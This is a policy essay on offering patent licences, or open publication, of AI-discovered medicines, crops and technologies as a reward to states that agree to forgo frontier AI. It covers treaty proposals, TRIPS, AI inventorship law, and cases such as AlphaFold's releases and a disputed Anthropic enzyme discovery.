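# Licensing AI-generated medicines, crops and technologies to states that forgo frontier AI

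## The offer and the patent rules behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build it, most of them in the United States and China. Many researchers and some of those companies' executives think these systems could cause a catastrophe, and several have proposed international agreements under which most or all states would refrain from building them. A state that signed would be giving something up, so some of the proposals offer a reward. Policy researchers call this benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to widen international access to the gains from AI.

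A state that agrees not to develop frontier AI (a forgoing state) could be rewarded with money, the use of somebody else's AI, or a share in what AI-accelerated science produces. In the third case, a developer state (one whose companies or agencies build frontier AI) would keep its AI systems at home and pass on rights to the medicines, crop varieties and technologies that come out of them. The forgoing state could then make, buy or plant these without waiting for patents to expire.

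A state that forgoes frontier AI could be rich, like Norway, or poor, like Malawi. Developer states don't have to be rich either, since China builds frontier AI and was still a middle-income country on the World Bank's figures for 2023.

### Who has proposed it, and how precisely

The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to spread the civilian uses of nuclear energy while containing nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 included a version of that offer. Its preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to every party, including "any technological by-products" that the nuclear powers derive from weapons work. A drug found with the help of a frontier AI system would be a by-product in much the same sense.

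The bluntest AI version comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, deny chips to adversaries and build military superiority. The coalition would also offer the benefits of powerful AI to a widening circle of countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries did better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei did not list these benefits, though elsewhere in the essay he expected cures, better crops and clean energy, and guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He treated their spread as a job for philanthropy, public health and political advocacy, and never connected it to the terms of the entente.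 By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had added one concrete measure, harmonising the approval of medicines across the coalition so that AI-enabled drugs reach patients sooner. This would speed up regulators but would not give anyone a right to manufacture the drugs.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments. States would regulate their own frontier AI, those that gain most from it would share the benefits, and all of them would coordinate to keep chips and cloud computing from outsiders who might undercut the deal. Members would not have to forgo frontier AI entirely, since they could still develop systems that met the safety rules. O'Keefe suggests sharing benefits through subsidised access to deployed models, help with adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training and institution-building, and cash, but does not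 mention medicines or patents among them. He acknowledges that "we are far from understanding" what an attractive and just scheme would look like, and wants recipient states to take the lead in designing it.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), contains the most specific proposal for sharing scientific outputs. A single international facility would hold a monopoly on advanced AI, and signatories would ban all other training runs above a threshold, which they suggested setting at 10^24 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic a computer performs during training). They expected the facility's first products to be scientific breakthroughs, such as an extension of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, or a cure for cancer. They argued that the consortium could share its advances equally among all members, because giving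 information to one more recipient costs almost nothing, and that this prospect would persuade states to join. That reasoning holds for information but not for tablets, vaccines or seed, which somebody has to produce, and the proposal does not explain how members would turn the information into products.

The draft treaties are vaguer. Article VII of the text in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is a single sentence committing each party to collaborate in good faith on measures to ensure that the potential benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". A state could comply for decades without delivering any medicine. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, modelled their preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and included the aim of preserving access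 to AI's benefits. As inducements for reluctant states to join, they named security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions in reserve.

Unlike the entente, both drafts would stop frontier development everywhere, including in the United States and China, so nobody would be left running the systems whose discoveries a licensing promise would cover. Scher and colleagues would allow continued use of existing models and the building of narrow, application-specific ones, and a drug-discovery tool could fall under that exception. They also admit that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities. A promise of licences therefore fits best where some states, or one joint facility, carry on while others abstain, because a universal halt would leave less to license.

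Elsewhere, new cures appear on broader lists of what Washington might trade for restraint, usually alongside disaster-warning systems, clean energy, security guarantees and money. One reason to single them out is that, as O'Keefe pointed out, a state that receives chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) could leave the agreement and keep them. A state that leaves with a licence on a malaria drug has gained nothing that helps it build frontier AI. The drawback is that, for the same reason, rights to medicines leave the balance of power roughly where it was. A government that gives up a serious AI programme may want some of the power back, for instance through a say in how the remaining systems are used.

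*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), the fullest survey of the field, has no separate category for scientific outputs. It sorts the options into sharing the resources that go into AI (computing power, data, talent), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing financial proceeds. Its definition of benefit sharing is wide enough to include a licensed medicine, since it covers international access to AI's economic "or broader societal benefits".

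No agreement of this kind exists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies how one might end by assuming that the NATO states and China have signed it. Scher and colleagues state that the political will for the agreement they propose is missing. Any evidence on licensing as a reward therefore has to come from medicines and crops that human scientists discovered.

### What a patent, TRIPS and a licence do

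A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of filing. In exchange, the holder must publish a description clear enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. National and regional offices grant patents, each for its own territory, so no single patent covers the whole world. A company that patents a drug in the United States but never files in Malawi has no right to stop anyone in Malawi from making it.

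Most countries that lack a pharmaceutical industry import their medicines, so the exporting country's patents matter as well as their own. An Indian factory infringes an Indian patent by making the tablets, even if it ships them all to Malawi.

Until the 1990s countries could largely decide for themselves what to patent. India granted no patents on medicines as products from the early 1970s until 2005, and in that time it developed a large industry making generics (copies of a medicine by companies other than the originator). TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement setting minimum standards for intellectual property, ended this freedom. It obliges members to offer patents in every field of technology, for products as well as processes, and for at least 20 years from filing. A member that falls short can face a complaint from another member and, eventually, trade retaliation.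 But members may refuse to patent plants if they protect new plant varieties in some other effective way, so the legal position of an AI-designed wheat can differ sharply between neighbouring countries. Governments may also grant a compulsory licence, which permits the use of a patented invention without the holder's consent.

The least-developed countries, or LDCs, have the widest exemptions. They are the 44 or so states on a United Nations list based on income, health, education and economic vulnerability. WTO members have excused them from most of TRIPS until 1 July 2034, and a separate decision frees them from granting or enforcing patents on medicines until 1 January 2033. A country that leaves the list loses both exemptions early. In 2021 the UN General Assembly set November 2026 as the departure date for Bangladesh, which has the strongest drug industry of any LDC. The exemptions do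 not override national law, so an LDC whose own statute grants patents on medicines remains bound by that statute until its parliament changes it.

Amodei wrote in the 2026 essay that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. A molecule that entered that process in 2027 would finish in 2034 or 2035, after the medicines exemption had expired, while a patent filed in 2027 would run to 2047. WTO members have extended both exemptions before and may well do so again, but an LDC that gave up frontier AI because of them would be relying on a future vote.

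A licence is permission to do what a patent would otherwise forbid. In a voluntary licence, the patent holder keeps ownership and grants this permission on agreed terms, which set who may manufacture the product, in which countries it may be sold, for which diseases or uses, at what royalty and to what quality standard. A product may also be covered by several patents, on the molecule, the formulation and the manufacturing process, and a licence on one of them is of little use without the others. Unless the contract adds more, a licence does not provide a factory, regulatory approval or buyers.

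### What different recipients lack

A promise of patent rights may add little within a least developed country (LDC) for the next few years, since the law already lets it do without them. The promise could help abroad by freeing a manufacturer in India or Brazil to supply the LDC. LDCs mainly lack the means to use such rights: manufacturers, well-staffed regulators, and health budgets that can buy even a cheap product.

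Several middle-income states, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have capable drug companies and working regulators, but they must grant patents on medicines because no general exemption covers them any longer. Their companies could often make a patented product but are not allowed to without a licence, and their health services face prices set with richer buyers in mind. Permission is therefore most valuable to these states, but patent holders also have the most reason to refuse it, since these countries have a large and growing number of patients who can pay something. Some countries are both middle-income and LDCs, because the World Bank defines the first category and the United Nations the second. Dennis and colleagues follow the Bank and count as low- or middle-income any country with national income per head of $14,005 or less in 2023, while Bangladesh has been a middle-income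 country and an LDC at the same time.

A rich state that forgoes frontier AI can buy the medicine anyway, since its regulator will approve it and its insurers will pay, perhaps after negotiating the price. Dennis and colleagues raise redundancy as a general objection to benefit sharing, because a special programme adds little if markets would spread the gains quickly. The objection is strong for a country like Norway. By abstaining, such a state stands to lose industry, bargaining power and security of supply. A discount would hardly justify a treaty, but a licence could make up for part of that loss if it let the state's own firms manufacture the medicine or guaranteed deliveries in a shortage.

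The states with the most to give up are mainly rich, while the rights would matter most to patients in states with little to give up. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main hosts of frontier developers, and named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were trying to join them. Malawi has no prospect of training a frontier model soon, so its signature would add little immediate restraint. It may still be worth having. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to reach every country, because development would otherwise move to whichever country came next, and O'Keefe wants broad membership for the sake of legitimacy. But there is reason to doubt how generous developer states would be to the states whose abstention is easiest to obtain.

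### From a discovery to a patient or a farmer

Suppose an AI system in California proposes a molecule in 2027 that turns out to cure drug-resistant tuberculosis, and Malawi has signed the agreement. At least six things have to go right before a patient there takes a pill. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance, all six would happen about 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to 26 per cent. Real failures tend to occur together, because a country with money tends to have a regulator and clinics as well. Some countries would therefore receive nearly everything on the list and others nearly nothing.

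The government that signed the treaty may not own any rights to the molecule, which could belong to the AI company, a drug company that used its software, a university, or several of them together. To license it, the government would need to have bought the rights, reserved them when it funded the research, or passed a law to obtain them. MAGIC would avoid this problem only if the consortium itself kept ownership of its discoveries.

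Next, the owner has to grant a licence that covers the countries where the product will be made as well as those where it will be sold. A licence to sell in Malawi is useless if the only factory willing to make the product is in India and the licence does not cover manufacture there.

The next step is regulatory approval. The originator must show that the drug is safe and works, and a generic maker must then show a regulator that its copy is equivalent. The company may never apply in a small market. A genetically engineered crop needs biosafety approval instead, and some governments have no working procedure for granting it.

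Making a product reliably also takes know-how, the knowledge that is not patented. A good chemist may learn most of what is needed to make a simple pill from its published patent. For a vaccine or an antibody, which living cells produce, a manufacturer also needs cell lines, process settings and quality tests that the patent does not contain.

Somebody must pay for production. Competition between generic makers can push a medicine's price down towards the cost of making it, but a manufacturer will not start a production line if patients and their health ministry cannot cover that cost. Improved seeds face the same obstacle when farmers have no cash at planting time.

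The last step is delivery, and Amodei himself observed that eradicating a disease takes more than developing a cure. Seed companies have to multiply a new variety over several seasons, dealers have to stock it, and farmers have to trust it enough to risk a harvest on it. Whatever rights Malawi holds, patients will not get the tuberculosis drug unless a laboratory has tested whether their infection is resistant. They also need a clinic within reach and a health worker who sees them through the course.

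## Who owns a discovery made with AI

In the tuberculosis example, Malawi's licence depends on somebody holding a patent on the molecule. When an AI system did much of the inventing, it is unclear whether anybody can hold that patent and, if so, who.

Patent offices apply roughly the same tests to every invention. A human must have invented it. It must be new and involve an inventive step, meaning it would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The application must disclose how to reproduce it.

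### The human inventor

Most of the case law on AI inventors comes from a campaign by Stephen Thaler, an American physicist and computer scientist who built an AI system called DABUS. In July 2019 he applied for US patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named DABUS as the sole inventor because, he said, he had contributed nothing to the ideas. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, upheld the refusal because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

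The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. It also rejected Thaler's fallback argument that owning the machine entitled him to patents on what it produced. The European Patent Office, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan, New Zealand and Canada turned him down too, according to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*. The Japan News' *AI Can't Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications* (2026) reports that Japan's Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in March 2026, leaving in place a lower court's view that patents for AI-created inventions would need a wider public discussion first. India, whose factories would make many of the generics, also requires a human inventor, according to Singh, Sareen and Joshi's *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*.

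Some countries have been more accommodating. Germany's Federal Patent Court let Thaler name himself as the person who "prompted" DABUS to create the invention. A Swiss court indicated in June 2025 that somebody who supplied training data, shaped the system's processing and recognised the result as patentable could count as the inventor. South Africa's patent office granted the patent without examining its substance. The same could happen in other forgoing states whose offices register patents without examining them. A discovery that the developer state refused to patent could then be patented there, and local manufacturers would need permission that American ones did not.

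Thaler's cases were unusually simple because he denied having contributed anything. The Federal Circuit expressly left open what happens when people invent with the help of AI, which is how companies look for drugs. Under American law, the answer depends on "conception", which courts define as the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

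Suppose two chemists want a drug for resistant tuberculosis. Anna gives an AI model the name of a bacterial enzyme, asks for a compound that blocks it, and sends the top result to a laboratory, which finds that it works. Ben uses the same model, but he chooses where on the enzyme the compound should bind and discards most of the model's suggestions. He makes the six most promising candidates and finds that the best one also blocks a human enzyme, so he redesigns part of the molecule until it no longer does. Ben has a specific solution in mind by the time he settles on the redesigned molecule, if not earlier, while Anna starts with a goal and then recognises a result as useful.

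Anna would have struggled to qualify as an inventor under USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). It required a significant contribution to each claim (a numbered statement of what a patent covers) from at least one person. Merely presenting a problem to an AI system, or recognising that its output was valuable, might not be enough. She could still have argued that she qualified, because the office accepted that a carefully built prompt could be a significant contribution, and that in unpredictable fields a person might complete the conception of an invention only by running a successful experiment.

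The office withdrew all of this in November 2025. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) uses the "significant contribution" test only to decide whether several people are joint inventors, so the test does not apply to one person working with AI. The guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the old conception standard unchanged. The law firm Cooley (2026) reads this as the end of a heightened standard for AI-assisted work.

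It is unclear whether Anna now passes. Once she has read the structure, she knows every feature of the molecule, and the office quotes old case law that lets an inventor take ideas from books or conversation. But the idea must still form in her mind, and the notice does not explain whether reading it off a screen counts. Examiners presume that the people named on an application are its true inventors, so she would probably get her patent. A rival could later challenge it, though, and a court need not follow the office's guidance. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* adds that the new guidance ignores differences between kinds of AI model, although conception may depend on them.

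Insilico Medicine has said it used AI to identify the target of rentosertib and generative AI to design the drug's structure. Rentosertib treats fibrosis (the scarring of organs) and is entering the last stage of clinical trials. Its two US patents list only people as inventors. The law firm Steptoe compared the patents with the company's scientific publications. One Insilico system ranked a signalling protein called TNIK first among possible targets, and another ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules. Insilico's scientists chose where on TNIK the molecule should bind, added a further chemical constraint, and selected from a varied set of candidates. The company also keeps records of what each named inventor contributed.

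These choices put Insilico's scientists closer to Ben than to Anna, though picking a binding site and ranking candidates is a smaller contribution than redesigning a molecule by hand. Steptoe takes no view on whether the patents are valid, but it explains why a mistake in naming the inventors would be serious. A patent holder can normally correct a wrong list of inventors. If a court found that the AI system had conceived the invention, there would be no human to add, and the Federal Circuit held in April 2026 that a patent is invalid if its list is wrong and cannot be corrected. Anyone could then make the drug, including a state that had accepted a licence on it as part of its reward for giving up frontier AI. Negotiators should therefore value a licence on a heavily AI-designed drug at less than a licence on an ordinary one.

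Goldstein and Holman (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, regard the comparison with laboratory equipment as a legal fiction that cannot last. They want American law to let the owner of an invention file without naming an inventor. This would remove the uncertainty and give forgoing states a definite owner to negotiate with, but some molecules that those states might otherwise have copied freely would also be patented.

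### Novelty, inventive step and disclosure

To be patented, a molecule must be new as well as have a human inventor. AI tools can generate enormous numbers of chemical structures, and anyone can post them in a public database. An article on the legal site Mondaq warns that a molecule already posted may no longer count as new when a company later tries to patent it. Neither the patent office nor the federal courts have settled to what extent such postings block patents. Some people might post molecules deliberately to keep them free for everyone.

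*Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery*, written by the legal adviser Christopher Garrison for Medicines Law & Policy, argues that routine use of AI may make new drugs increasingly obvious, and so unpatentable, even where people remain involved. Patent law judges inventive step by what would be obvious to an ordinary skilled person using ordinary tools. If every medicinal chemist can ask a model for a compound that blocks a given enzyme, and the model reliably returns the same few answers, it becomes hard to call any of those compounds inventive.

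Garrison presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and there are reasons to doubt that it will come soon. Under the American statute, how an invention was made does not count against it, so a company's own use of AI does not show that its invention was obvious. The test is whether others in the field would have reached it with the tools they had when the company filed. Candidates that look good on a computer also often fail in the laboratory. *Insilico Medicine* (2025), a post on the patent law blog IPKat, suggests that AI can even help the patent holder by supplying evidence that a compound had unexpected benefits.

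Garrison's argument is weakest in the situation that a licensing promise assumes, in which developer states keep their best systems at home. Those systems would not be ordinary tools, and their discoveries would not be obvious to chemists who lack them. Discoveries made with a closely held frontier model would therefore remain patentable for longer than those made with a model that every chemist has. Forgoing states would then need licences, partly because of the restrictions they had agreed to.

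The disclosure test is easiest to meet for simple drugs. A patent on a new compound has to describe how to make the compound and what it does, but usually not how anyone found it. IPKat gives the example of an earlier Insilico patent on TNIK-blocking compounds. The US office granted it even though it doesn't describe the AI search, which the company described at length in a scientific journal. A licensee therefore learns how to make the drug but not how to find others.

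Antibodies are harder, because a company may claim a whole family of them after making only a few. Cooley expects challengers to argue that patents relying heavily on AI do not adequately describe such inventions or enable others to make them. The law firm Finnegan noted that, as of June 2025, the US patent office had issued no guidance on how novelty, obviousness or disclosure apply to AI-assisted drugs.

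### What each outcome leaves to license

If the discovery passes the tests, the owner has a patent to license, on terms that a court can enforce.

If a discovery made with AI does not meet the requirements for a patent, there is no patent to license. A forgoing state can copy the drug, but so can everyone else, including states that never signed the agreement. It has therefore received no reward for abstaining. The freedom to copy may also be of limited use. Regulators in many countries protect the originator's trial data for some years even without a patent, and a company that expects no patent may never pay for the trials. Garrison fears that vital areas of research could lose industry funding as a result, though he thinks governments might respond by changing patent law or rewarding investment directly.

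A company can also protect what it knows as a trade secret, which requires no publication and lasts as long as the information stays secret. An article on Mondaq mentions this as a way to protect information that cannot be patented because of inventorship problems. Secrecy works badly for a simple pill, because a competent laboratory can buy one and work out what is in it. It works much better for manufacturing processes, test results, datasets and the AI model itself. Another Mondaq article argues that drug companies should expect more of their value to lie in such assets, and that a firm may own the patent on a drug and still depend on someone else's data.

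For a forgoing state, secrecy is the worst of these outcomes. A patent application normally becomes public long before the patent expires, and a government can override a patent with a compulsory licence, but no one can apply for a licence on a discovery they have not heard of. An agreement that promised "patent rights" would not cover secret material, so it would have to name data and manufacturing information separately and require companies to report discoveries they chose not to patent. Companies would strongly resist this requirement, and inspectors would find it hard to check compliance. A strict rule on human inventorship could make the problem worse by pushing companies that automate their research to keep discoveries secret instead of patenting them.

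### Developer, user, drug company or state

A patent initially belongs to the inventors, who usually sign it over to their employer. The company that built the AI model has a weak claim on this basis. *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, a worked example that the USPTO issued under the 2024 guidance, illustrates this. A data scientist trains and maintains a general model that predicts how strongly compounds bind to proteins. A colleague runs about 20,000 known compounds through it, and a professor and her postdoctoral researcher test the top six and modify the best. Only the professor and the postdoctoral researcher are inventors. In a second version, the colleague builds a new model for this one problem, the professor defines what it should optimise, and the model generates the winning molecule. The colleague and the professor are then the inventors, although neither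 drew the structure.

The developer of a general-purpose system like Claude or ChatGPT is in the same position as the data scientist. It trained its model without any particular drug in mind, so it would normally have to obtain a share by contract. According to Drug Discovery News, when drug companies hire AI specialists, the contract typically assigns the molecule to the drug company, which wants to be sure that the AI firm cannot claim it later. Cooley (2024) notes that research collaborations, however, often divide ownership according to who counts as an inventor under American law. If nobody does, such a clause assigns the molecule to no one.

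Jones Day's *AI Meets The Lab* (2026) describes deals between AI providers and drug companies that range from those in which the provider earns royalties and payments when a drug passes agreed milestones to subscriptions that give it no financial interest in whether any drug succeeds. A provider with a royalty could give it up in favour of forgoing states, but one that sells subscriptions may have nothing to give up except its right to set the terms on which customers use the model. Providers can change those terms, so the version that matters is the one in force when the customer made the discovery.

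A developer state may be unable to grant the licences it promises, because hosting an AI company gives it no title to what the company's customers discover, and those customers may be anywhere. If a Swiss drug company used an American model to find the tuberculosis molecule, the United States would have promised rights that belonged to the Swiss company. Switzerland might itself be a forgoing state and owe nothing under the agreement. A developer state could require its AI companies to sell access only to customers who agree to license their discoveries in forgoing states. But drug companies want rights free of such obligations, and some would move to a provider in a state without the requirement. Every developer state would have to adopt the rule, and even then a company could avoid it by running an older model itself.

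### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered a "novel enzyme system" in the DNA of viruses that might lead to a new gene-editing tool. According to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a Scripps News article with reporting by CNN, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one unusual enzyme. Outside scientists found the result interesting but preliminary, since nobody at Anthropic had yet worked out what the sequences do.

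Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had not published. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports his claim that the group had shared key findings with Anthropic by using Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. He raised the possibility that the company had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic denied it, saying that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biologists had no access to any. It also said that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

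Both accounts could be true, because two groups can find the same thing in public data. Mestre has shown that leakage was possible, but not that it happened. Outsiders cannot test Anthropic's denial without access to its training records, and Anthropic had not published its exact prompts.

If Anthropic applied for a patent, Mestre's unpublished work would not normally count against the application's novelty, so Anthropic could win if it had made the discovery independently and filed first. If it had taken the idea from him, it would not have invented anything, since American courts do not treat deriving and appreciating another person's invention as conception. Even if Anthropic's own account is true, it would have difficulty naming a human inventor. It advertised the discovery as made "with only high-level direction from our scientists", which is close to a description of Anna, and the more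 credit it gives to Claude, the weaker the case for any inventor on its staff. Mestre's group, which had done four years of its own work, would find it much easier to name one.

The dispute also affects what forgoing states would want from an agreement besides licences. Their scientists already enter unpublished results every day into models run by companies in developer states. Jones Day treats the provider's right to train on such material as a central point of conflict in drug deals. Large drug companies have lawyers to negotiate that right, but a university laboratory in a forgoing state may accept the standard terms. If its findings reached a later model, its government could end up asking a foreign company for a licence on work that began in its own country.

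## Publishing discoveries for anyone to use

A company or government can also give a discovery away by publishing the molecule, gene sequence or design. After that, nobody in any country needs its permission to use what it published.

### What publication prevents

Patent offices compare each application with the prior art, which is everything public anywhere in the world before the filing date. If a company posts the structure of the tuberculosis molecule on Monday, with a method for making it, a rival who applies for a patent on the same molecule on Tuesday should fail. The description has to be good enough to work from, so a bare list of a billion computer-generated structures blocks patents less reliably than a short list with methods for making them. The United States, Japan and South Korea let inventors file for up to a year after their own publication, so a company could publish a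 discovery for anyone to use and still patent it there. A treaty that relied on publication would have to forbid this.

Publication doesn't stop anyone from patenting what they add to a discovery. According to *Commercialization pathways*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a drug's several patents and the protection of its trial data can together keep generics off the market for 20 to 25 years after the discovery. Suppose patients have to take the published tuberculosis drug four times a day, and a company then patents a once-daily tablet. Malawi may freely use the original, but its doctors will want the tablet, because patients are more likely to finish the course. India's patent law is stricter than most on this point, refusing patents on new uses of known substances and on new forms of them that work no better.

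### Two releases of AlphaFold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has released two generations of AlphaFold on very different terms. In July 2021 it and EMBL-EBI, a European public institute, opened a free database of more than 350,000 protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, including the full set of human proteins. According to Stroe, later additions covered 27 more organisms, 17 of them linked to neglected tropical diseases. The total passed 200 million in 2022 and had reached 240 million by 2026 (TechBriefly, *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions*). Anyone, including drug companies, may reuse the predictions if they give credit.

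*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3 million users in more than 190 countries, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. Google DeepMind's earlier *Solving an extinction mystery* reported 2 million users, 600,000 of them in low- and middle-income countries. Their share has risen from about 30 per cent to about a third, according to these company figures. But low- and middle-income countries include China, India and Brazil and hold more than four-fifths of the world's people, so a third of users is well below their share of the population. The totals also don't distinguish a user in Shanghai from one in Malawi, or show whether either found anything useful.

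Hassabis and colleagues cite an independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab suggesting that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more novel experimental protein structures. Stronger laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner, which would explain part of the difference. The same analysis found that research linked to AlphaFold 2 was significantly more likely than typical structural biology to be cited in a patent, so free information about proteins often seems to end up in proprietary products.

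AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including the small ones that make up most drugs. At first, researchers could use it only through a website that limited the kinds of prediction they could run. DeepMind said the website supported research while protecting its commercial interests, according to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind, uses the technology to design medicines.

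DeepMind published the code that November and began giving the model's weights to academic researchers on request. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) lists universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational, journalistic and government bodies as eligible, all for non-commercial work. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, nobody may use the model or its predictions in connection with commercial activity, train a similar model on the predictions, or pass the weights outside their organisation. According to HKU's *AlphaFold 3*, every user at the University of Hong Kong must request a personal copy, and approval is entirely at DeepMind's discretion. The website remains open for non-commercial use, with a smaller choice of molecules, and by late 2025 it had produced more than 8 million predictions for thousands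 of researchers.

A generic manufacturer in a forgoing state can build on the AlphaFold 2 database but may not use AlphaFold 3. A public university in the same state can use AlphaFold 3 if DeepMind approves, and may publish what it finds, but it can't pass a promising prediction to a local drug company for commercial development. DeepMind put the fewest restrictions on the information furthest from a saleable drug. Two releases can't establish a general rule, but other companies have the same commercial motive to restrict information closer to a product, which suggests they will be least willing to share the discoveries that forgoing states would most want.

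### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, in a public online repository. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that they carry an open-source licence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

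Mathematics is close to ideal for this kind of release. Nobody can patent a theorem, so OpenAI gave up no exclusive market, and a reader who understands a proof needs nothing else to use the result. Even so, other people had to do much of the checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts near his field, found seven relevant, and said that only one had a formal proof that a computer could check. About 42 per cent of the main results in the whole release had such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica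 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Medicine has no equivalent of a computer-checked proof. Researchers have to test a candidate drug in people, which takes time, and most candidates fail. A release of 722 molecules on the same terms would give health ministries a list of candidates without showing which ones work, and someone would still have to pay for the trials.

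Mathematicians were in a similar position to a forgoing state, because they received the results while OpenAI kept the model. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, whose recommendations OpenAI says it drew on, had warned a week earlier of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era, but the Association for Human Mathematics called it a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wanted the company to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. Some of the resentment came from an earlier quarrel over credit, but a state that had given up its own AI programme might well react to free results in the same way.

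### What release does better than a licence

WIPO treats dividing licensing rights by disease, region and income as normal and useful, since it lets a company sell cheaply in poor markets while charging more in rich ones. But each division has to be negotiated, and a country can be left out of the better terms. Publishing a molecule for anyone to use avoids these divisions. An Indian factory could make the tuberculosis drug for Malawi, Brazil and Norway without asking the discoverer, although it might still need permission to use a patented ingredient or manufacturing process.

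Publication is also permanent. A licence can end because a manufacturer breaks a term, the company's new owners dispute it, or the treaty behind it collapses, but a published discovery remains prior art in all these cases. A forgoing state has good reason to value this, since it may abstain from frontier AI for decades while governments in the developer states change.

### Who pays for the trials

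The main objection to release is that a published molecule may never become a medicine. Late-stage trials of a new drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company normally recovers the money by being the only seller for some years. If competitors can legally copy the molecule as soon as a regulator approves it, the company will prefer to test a different one. The legal scholar Benjamin Roin argued in 2009 that drug companies routinely drop promising compounds when earlier publications leave them without strong patents. Data exclusivity, the legal protection of the originator's trial data, reduces the problem, but it is usually much shorter than a patent.

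AI could make this problem worse. If people post AI-generated molecules in bulk to keep them free, there might be no commercial reason to test the promising ones.

Non-profit drug developers have found ways around the problem. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes founded in 2003, worked with the French company Sanofi on ASAQ, a malaria treatment that combines two existing drugs in one tablet. They chose not to patent it and launched it in 2007 at a target price of under a dollar for an adult course. Health services have since received hundreds of millions of treatments. But doctors already knew that both ingredients worked, so ASAQ needed far less testing than a new molecule would.

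Fexinidazole is a closer test. A sponsor did take it up, but only after it had gone unused for about twenty years. The German company Hoechst had studied it and dropped it in the 1980s, and DNDi came across it in 2005 while searching old compounds for a sleeping sickness treatment. By then nobody could patent the molecule itself. DNDi raised money from governments and charities and ran the trials, with Sanofi as its industrial partner. In the main trial, of 394 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, the tablets succeeded in 91 per cent of cases, against 98 per cent for the standard treatment, which involves infusions in hospital. The European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion in 2018.

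The Medicines for Malaria Venture, founded in 1999, is a mixed example of open publishing because it has often accepted its industrial partners' patents in exchange for commitments on price and supply. Its most open project was the Malaria Box, a set of 400 compounds that it sent free to laboratories around the world, asking them to publish what they learned. The compounds gave researchers starting points, but someone still had to pay to turn any of them into a drug.

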